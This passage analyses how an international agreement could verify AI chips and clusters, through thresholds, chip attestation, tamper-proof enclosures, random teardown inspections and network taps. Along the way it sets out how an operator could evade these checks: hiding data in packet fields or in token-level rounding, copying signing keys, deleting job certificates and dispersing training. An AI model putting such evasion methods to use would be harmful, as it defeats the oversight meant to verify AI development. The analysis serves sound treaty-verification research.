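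Chips near a threshold are harder to classify. One article says Cambricon's Siyuan 590 performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,096. A slide that reportedly comes from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 5,520. The brokerage Bernstein puts the TPP at 4,493. The 4,800 threshold would cover the chip on the slide's figure but not on the other two. Inspectors could find out by testing a chip, if Cambricon gave them access.

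### H100-equivalents and what they leave out

Adding up different chips requires a common unit, and most analysts use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a TPUv7 counts as 2.3 and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds. Using 16-bit speed or TPP instead seldom changes the result much, because a chip usually does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's B300 is one exception. It does about three times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so it equals 7.5 of Huawei's Ascend 950s by TPP but only about five by dense 8-bit speed. The ten-to-one ratio from Tom's Hardware's 8-bit figures appears to include the B300's extra speed on data full of zeros.

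A unit based on speed ignores how fast a chip reads its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 that the company slowed down for the Chinese market, moves from last place to second when memory counts instead of speed:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | about 36,400 | at least 14.6 | 7.4 |
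| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,480–12,800 | about 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Memory bandwidth matters most for running finished models, since a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Training usually depends more on raw computing speed, and Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training. An agreement that limits training could therefore use H100-equivalents with fair confidence. An agreement that limits how widely a state runs its models would also have to measure memory bandwidth. Otherwise, the Prover could fill a data centre with chips like the H20 and declare less than a sixth of the H100-equivalents it would declare for the same number of H100s.

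Interconnect speed changes the comparison again. Nvidia's H800, another model for China, had the same TPP as the H100 but less than half the bandwidth to other chips, which put it behind the H20 on this measure. DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on H800s.

### A treaty definition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines AI chips by purpose, as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It names GPUs and TPUs and allows for hardware that could be effectively repurposed for AI.

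They admit that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their main rule applies to clusters. Any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second) or memory (1,280 gigabytes) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second. Their examples include a pod of 32 sixth-generation TPUs and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs.

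Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit their limits on training. They would require approval for runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision and half of their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. A set that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one.

The memory test is stricter than the speed test for many chips, especially Chinese ones. It takes 20 or 21 Ascend 910Cs to exceed the limit on speed, but only 11 to exceed the limit on memory, because each has 128 gigabytes. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which has 80 gigabytes, the number drops from 46 to 62, depending on which speed figure is used, to 17. Because memory capacity is much easier to check than speed, the memory test removes most of the argument over Cambricon's specifications. It would do little to catch a fast chip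 with little memory, such as Cerebras's, but the speed test covers that case.

Defining clusters instead of chips only postpones the problem of defining an AI chip. The draft also requires inspectors to follow new AI chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared cluster, so inspectors have to know which products to follow before those products belong to any cluster. Scher and colleagues leave that definition to an unwritten annex. Their wider category of advanced chips also excludes any chip made on a process older than 28 nanometres, however fast it is. Most digital accelerators would gain little from that exemption, but analog and photonic designs might gain more.

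### Gaming cards

Harack and colleagues base their verification schemes on AI-specialised chips because these far outperform other hardware, though the best consumer GPUs come close. Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, which implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,200 per card, above the US export-control threshold of 4,800. The US rules therefore let exporters notify the government of a sale, instead of seeking an ordinary licence, when a fast chip's maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. This works tolerably for Nvidia, which earns close to 90 per cent of its revenue from data centres and has little reason to pass off its accelerators as consumer products, but a state that makes its own chips could label them however it liked.

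Under the MIRI draft, 49 such cards in one building would form a covered cluster, but these clusters would be hard to find. Tracking every gaming card from the factory would mean following sales to millions of households, and the draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters.

Splitting a job across clusters makes this worse. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology report that several experts in their working group thought a threshold for renting chips through the cloud might have to fall by a factor of ten if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters. The same reasoning would lower MIRI's limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents, or about five gaming cards, which plenty of enthusiasts own. Scher and colleagues consider lowering it only to eight H100-equivalents, and they rely on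 the 25-gigabit rule and the memory limit to make dispersed training slow. Training methods that need less communication between sites could weaken those safeguards. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that such methods will work with little loss of efficiency.

### Who changes the number

Treaties have often used fixed numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that a number prevents disputes over the meaning of vaguer terms. But a threshold for AI chips would become outdated faster than a limit on explosive yield, because chips keep improving. The H100 was a leading accelerator in 2023 but had been overtaken by 2025. It is also easier to design a chip that falls just below a threshold than to disguise the size of an explosion.

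Nvidia has twice designed chips to fit within US export controls, and the US has then restricted those chips too. The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept the full speed of its best chips but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, replaced the interconnect speed test with one for performance density in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and the US government blocked that chip in April 2025.

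In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved in the other direction by offering case-by-case review to exports to China with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, the rule's examples, both fit under these limits. In just over three years the American definition has used interconnect speed, density and memory bandwidth, each alongside TPP. The United States could make these changes quickly because it didn't need anyone else's consent.

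Acting quickly also has drawbacks. The agency received 43 responses to its 2022 rule, in which some people complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, or that officials should have consulted the industry first. The agency replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Samsung's rush of memory sales to China before the December 2024 controls took full effect suggests this concern was justified. A treaty body that publicly debated each revision would give at least as much warning.

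The MIRI draft makes a technical body responsible for revisions. Its director could change the size threshold for covered clusters immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto. The director's emergency power doesn't extend to the definition of an AI chip. If Huawei released an accelerator that fell outside the definition, the technical body could propose a correction, but China could block it, just as the United States could block a correction aimed at a Google chip.

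That leaves a technical body too weak to keep up with the designers, although a fixed number would do worse. A more promising fix is to change what happens while the two sides disagree. Scher and colleagues already propose a similar rule for factories: if inspectors cannot monitor a plant, it must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts the arrangements. An agreement could likewise cover any new chip above a low speed until its maker hands over samples for testing and the body exempts it. A veto would then delay the maker instead of protecting it. Either government could abuse this rule to delay the other's car processors or gaming cards, so the agreement would also need a deadline after which the chip's status depends only on the test results.

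## Security features built into the chip

Inspectors need to know what a state's accelerators are doing as well as how many it has. Many chips can already produce a signed statement of their identity and the software they are running, a feature called attestation. Cloud customers use it to check a rented machine before sending it secret data. Baker and colleagues would use it to check on governments, which is much harder because a government may also control the company that made the chip.

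### From the fused key to the signed report

Attestation uses digital signatures. A signer signs a message with a private key, which must stay secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed since it was signed. If the private key exists only inside one chip, a valid signature must have come from that chip.

Nvidia's H100 shows how this works in practice:

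1. During production, the factory burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. Nvidia then issues a certificate, a signed document confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine H100. The key and the circuits around it form the chip's root of trust.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. This is secure boot. In the H100's confidential mode, only firmware that Nvidia has signed can run, as ACM Queue explains.
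3. The chip measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the original. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives an example from BlueField-3, a network processor. One 384-bit hash covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of replaceable firmware, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.
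4. The chip opens a secure session with software on the server's main processor, then signs a report containing the measurements. The party asking for the report can include a fresh random number, so that the operator can't send an old report again.
5. Nvidia's attestation service checks the report. As Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe it, the service fetches the correct measurements from one Nvidia database, asks another whether the certificate is still valid, compares everything and returns a signed result.

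If the report passes, the customer releases the data, and the protected system hides it from the operator while the chip processes it. This is called confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that a GPU can't provide it alone and needs a CPU that can isolate a customer's software and encrypt its memory, using either Intel's or AMD's technology. According to Intel's documentation, trust in the GPU depends on trust in the CPU. An H100 customer therefore relies on both Nvidia and the CPU maker, neither of which usually runs the data centre.

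The result is only as good as four things on which the check relies:

| What the check relies on | Who controls it for an H100 | What a dishonest party could do | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private key in the chip | Nobody, if no copy exists | Use a copy to sign false reports | Set the key in front of inspectors |
| Certificates for genuine chips | Nvidia | Certify a fake chip | Let the Verifier certify chips it has examined |
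| Approval of firmware | Nvidia | Approve firmware that keeps false records | Require both sides' approval |
| The list of correct measurements | Nvidia | List altered firmware as correct | Produce the list together |

Nvidia's current products leave little room for these repairs. Some of its systems have a separate security chip, for which Nvidia does not support third-party attestation certificates. Intel lets customers check GPU reports locally, without sending them to Nvidia, but the local checker still gets its reference measurements and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia does share some control with the factories that make the switch trays in its servers. It keeps the upper levels of the certificate chain and gives each site its own key for certifying the devices made there.

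Baker and colleagues propose cancelling the designer's authority to approve firmware. They also propose that the Prover and the Verifier produce the list of correct measurements together, by simulating a proper start-up on a machine that hides each side's secrets from the other. If the Verifier alone approved firmware, it could block the Prover's updates or approve harmful ones. Requiring both signatures on every update would prevent this, but a political dispute could then leave a known security flaw unrepaired.

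### Keeping a log of AI work

A firmware measurement lets a Verifier check which system software is running, though not which AI model. The Verifier can then rely on that software to record everything else. Baker and colleagues sketch how this would work.

When the Prover loads a job, it also supplies a declaration in an agreed format that identifies the job as training or inference (running a finished model) and lists where the chips will keep the model's weights, the training data and any user data. The system software compares this declaration with what the chips actually do by examining the code and the movement of data during the job. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster isn't enough, because the Prover could hide a forbidden model's weights inside a harmless-looking output or generate training data inside the cluster. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine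 their results in operations that involve the weights, and the finished weights are the main output.

The system software could run the checks itself or sign a log that the Verifier tests later on a trusted cluster. The Verifier could also use confidential computing to run its tests on the Prover's own chips without either side seeing the other's secrets. The Prover then couldn't adapt a model to the questions, and the Verifier couldn't copy the model. Limiting the result to a pass or fail would leave almost no room to leak other information. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations along these lines with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

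These checks produce a certificate for each job, but the Prover could delete the certificates for jobs it wants to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could store a running count of their certificates where the operator can't change it. Chips could also slow down unless the Verifier regularly confirms that it has received their certificates. A third option is to compare the total computing time on the certificates with the time the chips had available. In a 30-day month, a cluster of 8,192 chips like China Telecom's has about 5.9 million chip-hours. If the certificates covered only 90 per cent of those hours, the missing time would be equivalent to 819 chips running non-stop. Some idle time is normal, so the Verifier would also need to know how busy the cluster was.

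The system software also has to stay in place. Chip makers often let owners switch secure boot off, so the Verifier would need either an update that removes the option or a hardware counter that records any time the chip spends running other firmware. A cluster could also contain a few chips without the logging software, which could exchange data with the other chips without leaving a record. To prevent this, each chip could require a certificate from the others before working with them.

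A general-purpose operating system is a poor basis for these features. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Hypervisors, which keep virtual computers on the same machine separate, can have as few as tens of thousands of lines. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who was confident that a hypervisor this small would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

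Reliably recognising AI work remains an open problem. Baker and colleagues ask researchers to find a way to verify the code and locate the weights and data even when the Prover disguises them. An open-source tool already issues a limited kind of certificate, but it doesn't solve this problem. Until someone does, a Verifier could misread even a genuine record.

### What each chipmaker offers

Nvidia's chips have the most developed security features. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, calls the H100 the first accelerator with comprehensive support for confidential computing. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but the software for this feature arrived only in July 2023. Chips can therefore gain security functions after customers have bought them, provided the cryptographic key and the start-up circuits are already in the silicon.

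At first, confidential mode covered one GPU at a time, too few to train a large model. A later mode for servers with H100s and H200s protects eight GPUs and the four switches that join them, but Nvidia removed encryption from the links between the GPUs to improve performance. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with those links encrypted. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that GPUs did not yet support this, but they expected the next generation to add it.

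Vera Rubin, the newest system, protects a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia, which sells the system, claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the encryption barely reduces speed. A run on 8,192 chips would fill 114 such racks, so the Verifier would need to link the racks' reports into one record of the job.

Nvidia also designed these features for an easier problem than treaty verification. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not intend confidential computing on the H100's generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Cloud customers can usually accept this, since they mostly want protection against other customers, intruders and a curious operator. Under a treaty, the operator would have the chips in its own building for years, perhaps with help from a state's laboratories.

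Many of these systems use AMD server CPUs even when the accelerators are Nvidia's, because these CPUs provide one of the two kinds of protected environment that Nvidia's GPUs can use. AMD therefore controls part of the chain of trust behind a report about an Nvidia GPU in those systems. Each protected environment gets its own temporary key for encrypting memory.

Baker and colleagues report that Google, Huawei and the British company Graphcore, like Nvidia, have built or announced some version of confidential computing. Amazon has been working on network cards that encrypt all traffic between its servers, according to Petrie and colleagues. Such encryption would keep outsiders from reading the data, but would not by itself give a Verifier a signed record of what the chips computed.

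Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs for the root of trust, so anyone can study the circuits that hold the key and check the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions both as candidates for verification hardware. An open design would help most with custom chips, because Google or Amazon could show outsiders how the root of trust works without revealing the rest of the accelerator. An open design would not settle who installs the key or who issues the certificates. Baker and colleagues add that a Verifier would have to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on the open part, since a designer could include it as a decoy.

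*Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a research prototype of confidential computing for Huawei's Ascend 910A, an early member of the family that includes the 910C. The system protects a customer's model and data even if the server's CPU is hostile, whereas Nvidia's relies on the CPU. The paper reports tests on generative AI workloads and concludes that the system is practical. A Chinese company could use such a system to keep its model secret on Huawei's cloud.

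A foreign Verifier would learn much less from Ascend-CC. The design protects the customer from the machine around the accelerator, but it relies on the accelerator itself to provide that protection. If Huawei had altered the accelerator, its reports would be worthless even though the encryption would still work. Moving the design to newer Ascend chips would not change this.

Built-in security has a mixed record, even when the designer isn't trying to undermine it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified Intel security component. Baker and colleagues, who collected these cases, also found that Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws, and that its leading chips lacked a separate unit devoted only to security. Apple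 has had more success with its phones. Breaking their secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. Apple achieved this through frequent updates, but it had a strong commercial motive and its attackers were mostly not states.

### Finding an independent signer

A signature is useful evidence if the signer has no reason to lie for the Prover. Suppose the US government wants to check an American cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, not the cloud company, controls the certificates and firmware. Nvidia might be reluctant to embarrass a large customer, but the two companies would have to conspire to deceive the government. Google both designs and runs its TPUs, so its signature would give the government no more assurance than its word.

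The picture changes when the Verifier is another country:

| Prover and its chips | Verifier | Who would vouch for the chips | Is that party independent of the Prover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, Nvidia GPUs | US government | Nvidia | Mostly |
| Google, TPUs | US government | Google | No |
| United States, Nvidia GPUs | China | Nvidia | Doubtful |
| United States, TPUs | China | Google | Doubtful |
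| China, Ascend chips | United States | Huawei | No |
| China, Nvidia GPUs | United States | Nvidia | Yes |

A Chinese inspector has about as much reason to trust Google's signature on a TPU as Nvidia's on a GPU, since both companies are under US government authority. Custom chips therefore pose a special problem mainly for a government regulating its own companies.

Nvidia's assurances may still be slightly more trustworthy than Huawei's, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world, and many of them would stop trusting its confidential computing if it were caught certifying false reports for the US government. Huawei has less foreign business to lose. But a company may not be able to refuse a secret order from its government, so a careful Verifier wouldn't rely on the company's commercial interests.

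Nvidia could sign reports about American chips in China for an American Verifier without the Prover's help. This seems to make those chips easier to verify, but China would have good reason to reject the arrangement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips that report their location, and suggests that the US government could use this to find smuggled chips and deactivate them in countries under export control. It describes a system whose rules "democratic nations" would agree on. A Chinese official reading this would see a security feature that lets a rival switch off Chinese data centres. Even if Nvidia never built such a function, it controls which firmware its chips accept in confidential mode, so Beijing would have to trust every future update as well as the chips it had already bought.

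The same fear applies to licences that the Verifier has to renew. Baker and colleagues suggest having a few of the Prover's own chips issue the licences, while the Verifier monitors all communication with those chips and so knows about each licence. The Prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure storage in case someone sabotaged the first set. The Verifier could then no longer switch off chips, but the arrangement would still depend on trustworthy licensing hardware in each accelerator.

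Having the Verifier help set the keys would do more for Ascend chips. Harack and colleagues note that one common scheme gives each chip its unique secret after manufacture. Inspectors could therefore take part in that step. Each side could supply a random number, which the chip would combine into a key that neither side knows. Huawei then couldn't keep a list of keys at the factory, but it could still design a chip that leaks the key later, so inspectors would have to examine the chip too.

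### Inspecting the finished chip

Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can do this for the most advanced chips. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and nobody has a way to image them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip doesn't prove that the others are clean.

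Inspecting chips during manufacturing could avoid the problem, but TSMC and Nvidia would be reluctant to reveal trade secrets to foreign inspectors, and their governments would see a military risk. China would presumably object just as strongly to American inspectors watching SMIC make Ascends.

Baker and colleagues think that tearing down a random sample of chips may be enough. Inspectors would check that the layers match the layout the designer disclosed, that the layout matches the disclosed circuit, and then that the circuit has no hidden functions. The chip industry already takes chips apart layer by layer to study failures and settle patent disputes.

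Random sampling works well against a large-scale change. A limit of 5,000 B300-equivalents corresponds to about 37,500 Ascend 950s. Suppose DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs contained that many altered chips, or 23 per cent of the total. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − 0.23)ⁿ

Sampling twelve chips would give inspectors about a 96 per cent chance of finding an altered one. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, the sample would cost $240,000, while the cluster would cost $3.2 billion. The calculation assumes that inspectors would always notice the alteration when they examined an altered chip under a microscope.

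Sampling works badly if the Prover needs to alter only a few chips. Harack and colleagues point out that a single modified chip inside a protected group could give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. If one chip in a cluster of 8,192 were modified this way, inspectors who destroyed 300 chips would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding it. This danger is greatest for a Verifier's secret tests and for the Prover's models. Sampling is better at catching a hidden training run, because that needs many chips. But copied keys could let someone sign false reports for many chips without altering any of them, and examining chips under a microscope cannot reveal whether a copy exists.

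Time is another constraint, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers and inspectors would have to scan features a few nanometres wide across a whole die. Baker and colleagues suggest using many microscopes at once, or scanning each layer on a different copy of the chip. The second approach assumes the copies are identical, which inspectors can't take for granted. Scanning only the security unit would save more time, but inspectors would still need to trace its connections to the rest of the chip to rule out a decoy.

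The designer would also have to disclose the chip's design. Rebuilding one chip's layout from its original description can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may not produce exactly the same layout each time. Checking the design for hidden functions is harder still. AI tools can speed up parts of that work, though Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* that engineers must confirm the results by simulation or formal proof. For Huawei, disclosure would mean showing the designs of its most valuable chips to a rival state's inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may do less harm than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designers' intellectual property, but that may not reassure Huawei.

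### A separate guard for each accelerator

If nobody can check an accelerator completely, a simpler device next to it can perform the security functions instead. Petrie and colleagues call their version a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places the accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Both sides could read the guarantee processor's open-source design and would monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and the processors.

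The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions going to and from the accelerator, signs statements about them, and encrypts what leaves the enclosure. Guarantee processors on different accelerators could combine their records, so the Verifier might learn that training a model took fewer operations than the limit without seeing the exact number. A guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run that exceeds a limit. The chip's owner, a government or a group of states could have the power to change those rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a firmware update every three months and stop the accelerator if none arrives.

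If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that erases the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. The response could also destroy the accelerator by blowing fuses inside it. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to stop even a determined state. Ansari thinks a state will eventually get into anything it owns, and would settle for enclosures that make tampering visible, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

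Which of them is right depends on where the chips are. Visible damage is enough if inspectors return regularly to a declared data centre. But if the state has moved the chips to a site that inspectors don't know about, nobody will look at the enclosures, and only an enclosure that destroys the keys or disables the accelerator would help. A state that makes its own accelerators could also leave the enclosure off some of them, so inspectors would still need the production counts from SMIC's factories.

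Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two ways of metering computation inside the accelerator. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop part of it. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. The other would reuse the counters that already record operations and data transfers in Nvidia's GPUs. This would be cheapest, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Both methods depend on the accelerator's designer being honest, so using them on an Ascend chip would mean trusting Huawei to build the blocks or write the firmware. The guarantee processor avoids much of this problem because it can come from a separate supply chain.

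It still needs several things from the accelerator:

- Every connection must pass through the guarantee processor, with no hidden radio, extra memory or unrecorded link.
- The designer must document the accelerator's instructions accurately, or the guarantee processor will record the wrong computation.
- The processor needs access to some of the accelerator's internal state, as well as its traffic.
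- If the system is to enforce rules, there must be a way to stop the accelerator that its owner can't bypass.

Huawei would have to cooperate on all four points, as would Google for a TPU. An inspector could test the documentation by running sample instructions and checking the results against it. A hidden link is harder to rule out, but the enclosure could block radio signals, and the wiring around an accelerator is far easier to inspect than the transistors inside it.

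The guarantee processor must also keep up with the accelerator's traffic. According to Nvidia, the newest version of NVLink, its connection between GPUs, carries 3.6 terabytes a second. A processor that inspects and encrypts traffic at that speed would itself be an advanced chip, and would be hard to verify for the same reasons as the accelerator. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the arrangement would reduce performance. Petrie and colleagues would also allow several accelerators to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, which would then handle only the slower traffic leaving the group but would monitor less of the computation. In Huawei's CloudMatrix, a guarantee processor covering anything smaller than the whole machine would also have to support Huawei's own interconnect.

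## Monitoring the network between chips

A network tap records the data passing through the cables that connect accelerators with each other or with the outside world. It doesn't need a signed report from the chip, so it could monitor an Ascend or a TPU without relying on assurances from Huawei or Google. But it has to be on the right cables and record data as fast as they carry it.

### From the cable to the trusted cluster

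*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap for the edge of a data centre, where prompts come in and answers go out. The tap sits just inside the point where the operator removes the internet's encryption, so it handles readable data. It groups the passing packets, hashes each group and sends only the hashes to the Verifier over a dedicated fibre. The Verifier records when each hash arrives. The hashes are cryptographic commitments, which bind the Prover to the data without revealing it to the Verifier.

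The Prover keeps the original data. Weeks or months later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover sends the prompts and answers behind them to the jointly inspected trusted cluster. The cluster runs the declared model on the same prompts, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. Matching hashes are strong evidence that the data centre did the work it declared. If the Prover misreports one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records has about a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, however much traffic the data centre handles.

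Larger groups of packets produce fewer hashes to store but make each check slower. Hashing every packet separately would, in the worst case, produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year for 100,000 H100-class GPUs. A single hash for a whole month would force the trusted cluster to redo a month of work to check it. Small groups could also reveal the Prover's secrets. If a packet is hashed on its own and contains only one token (a word or part of a word), the Verifier can hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in a packet or about 100 packets in a group. The Prover's own archive would take up to 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

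Taps between accelerators would record the computation more directly. In Baker and colleagues' proposed protocol, each tap keeps a random sample of the data, including kernels (the small programs that accelerators run). The Verifier reruns some kernels on trusted machines to confirm that the chip's instructions do what the maker says. It then has to show that the kernels and data amount to the declared program and nothing else. It could predict the traffic from the program or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this step unsolved. They also suggest a cruder check, in which the taps upload enough random data to fill most of the cluster's memory and then retrieve it. If the cluster returns all of the data, it had little memory left for a hidden model at that moment.

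The monitoring hardware that Harack and colleagues propose would commit to all the traffic crossing a "digital perimeter" around a cluster.

### A tap that both sides can accept

The Prover has reason to fear a foreign device on its cables. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, pieces of glass that divert some of the light in a fibre and contain no electronics. The Prover puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the Verifier, reads every bit and recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the data. China would therefore not have to trust the processor that makes the hashes, so an American Verifier could supply it.

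A dishonest operator could still hide messages in permitted traffic, either in packet header fields that the sender can fill freely or in the gaps between packets. The design includes a device that overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two.

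Hidden data is harder to remove from the answers themselves. Tiny differences in rounding can change which word a model chooses, so a checker has to tolerate some variation, and a cheater can use that variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The leak shrinks as the trusted cluster reproduces the original results more exactly.

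Edge taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but they don't detect the work itself. They also need guards and cameras, since someone could carry a hard drive out the door.

### How much data one accelerator sends

A GPU that generates 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes a token, sends 400 kilobytes a second to the outside world. An H100's connection to other servers, usually a 400-gigabit Ethernet or InfiniBand link, can carry 100 gigabytes a second counting both directions, or 250,000 times as much. Inside the server, Nvidia's NVLink connects eight H100s, each with 900 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. The B300 doubles that speed, and Vera Rubin doubles it again.

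Huawei connects Ascend 950s with its own interconnect, UnifiedBus, which uses electrical connections within a cabinet of 64 chips and fibre between cabinets. Google arranges TPUs in a three-dimensional grid where each chip has six neighbours. It wires cubes of 64 chips with copper and connects the cubes by fibre through optical switches. A cube has 384 link ends, of which 96 belong to links that leave the cube, so on average a quarter of a TPU's traffic capacity is on those links.

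The table gives the most data a tap would have to handle for one accelerator, based on the makers' stated speeds:

| Gigabytes a second crossing the boundary | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Google TPUv7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,400 | 4,000 | 7,400 |
| Between the chip and its fast neighbours | 900 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Out of the electrically wired group | 100 (server of 8) | up to 2,000 (cabinet of 64) | about 300 (cube of 64) |

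Recording all the traffic near the chip would cost more than the chip itself. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that hashing 3 terabits a second takes three to six mid-range FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture) at $5,000 each. At that rate, hashing all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take $36,000 to $72,000 of hardware, while the GPU costs $30,000. For an Ascend 950DT, the hardware would cost $80,000 to $160,000, at least four times the price that Epoch AI assumes for the chip.

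The alternative is to cover every link but record only a small, unpredictable part of the traffic. Cankaya's example is a unit of 256 H100s, whose connections to other units can carry 204.8 terabits a second. A splitter on every fibre would feed an optical switch, which would pass one fibre at a time to an FPGA. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic means handling about 20 gigabits a second, which one FPGA can do. Cankaya puts the cost at about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. The Prover can't tell which transfers the tap will catch, and each transfer is distinctive because a block of training updates depends on the exact data and weights that produced it.

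If a hidden job takes up 1 per cent of the traffic, 300 independent samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its transfers. The Verifier would still have to recognise that the transfer doesn't belong to any declared job, which again depends on rerunning declared work. A hash is only useful if the rerun reproduces the data to the last bit, so Cankaya suggests that taps could store the sampled data itself.

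### Copper, fibre and glass switches

Splitters only work on light, but NVLink runs over copper inside a server or rack. A copper tap has to receive the electrical signal, clean it up and send it on, which adds about 60 nanoseconds per hop with current devices. The other option is to copy data inside the NVLink switch, where it already exists as clean bits, but only Nvidia could build such a switch. Cankaya expects either option to be expensive and to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

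Huawei's use of fibre between cabinets could in principle make its machines easier to tap. Inspectors could fit splitters around groups of 64 Ascend chips without changing the chips themselves. The links would need light to spare, though, because diverting a tenth of it weakens the main signal by about half a decibel. Cankaya cites monitoring data from Meta's data centres which suggests that even this small loss would noticeably raise the failure rate, because some links already run close to their limit. A splitter that takes a twentieth would weaken the signal less but give the tap less light to read.

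Google's fibres are harder to tap than Huawei's seem to be. The links in modern TPU pods send light in both directions through one fibre at the same wavelength, so a tap would need extra parts to separate the directions, which would lose some of the light. Google's optical switches already account for much of the light loss the links can tolerate. These switches also steer beams without converting them to electrical signals, so they contain no bits to copy. Changing the transceivers would allow tapping but, with today's parts, would double the number of optical switches a pod needs.

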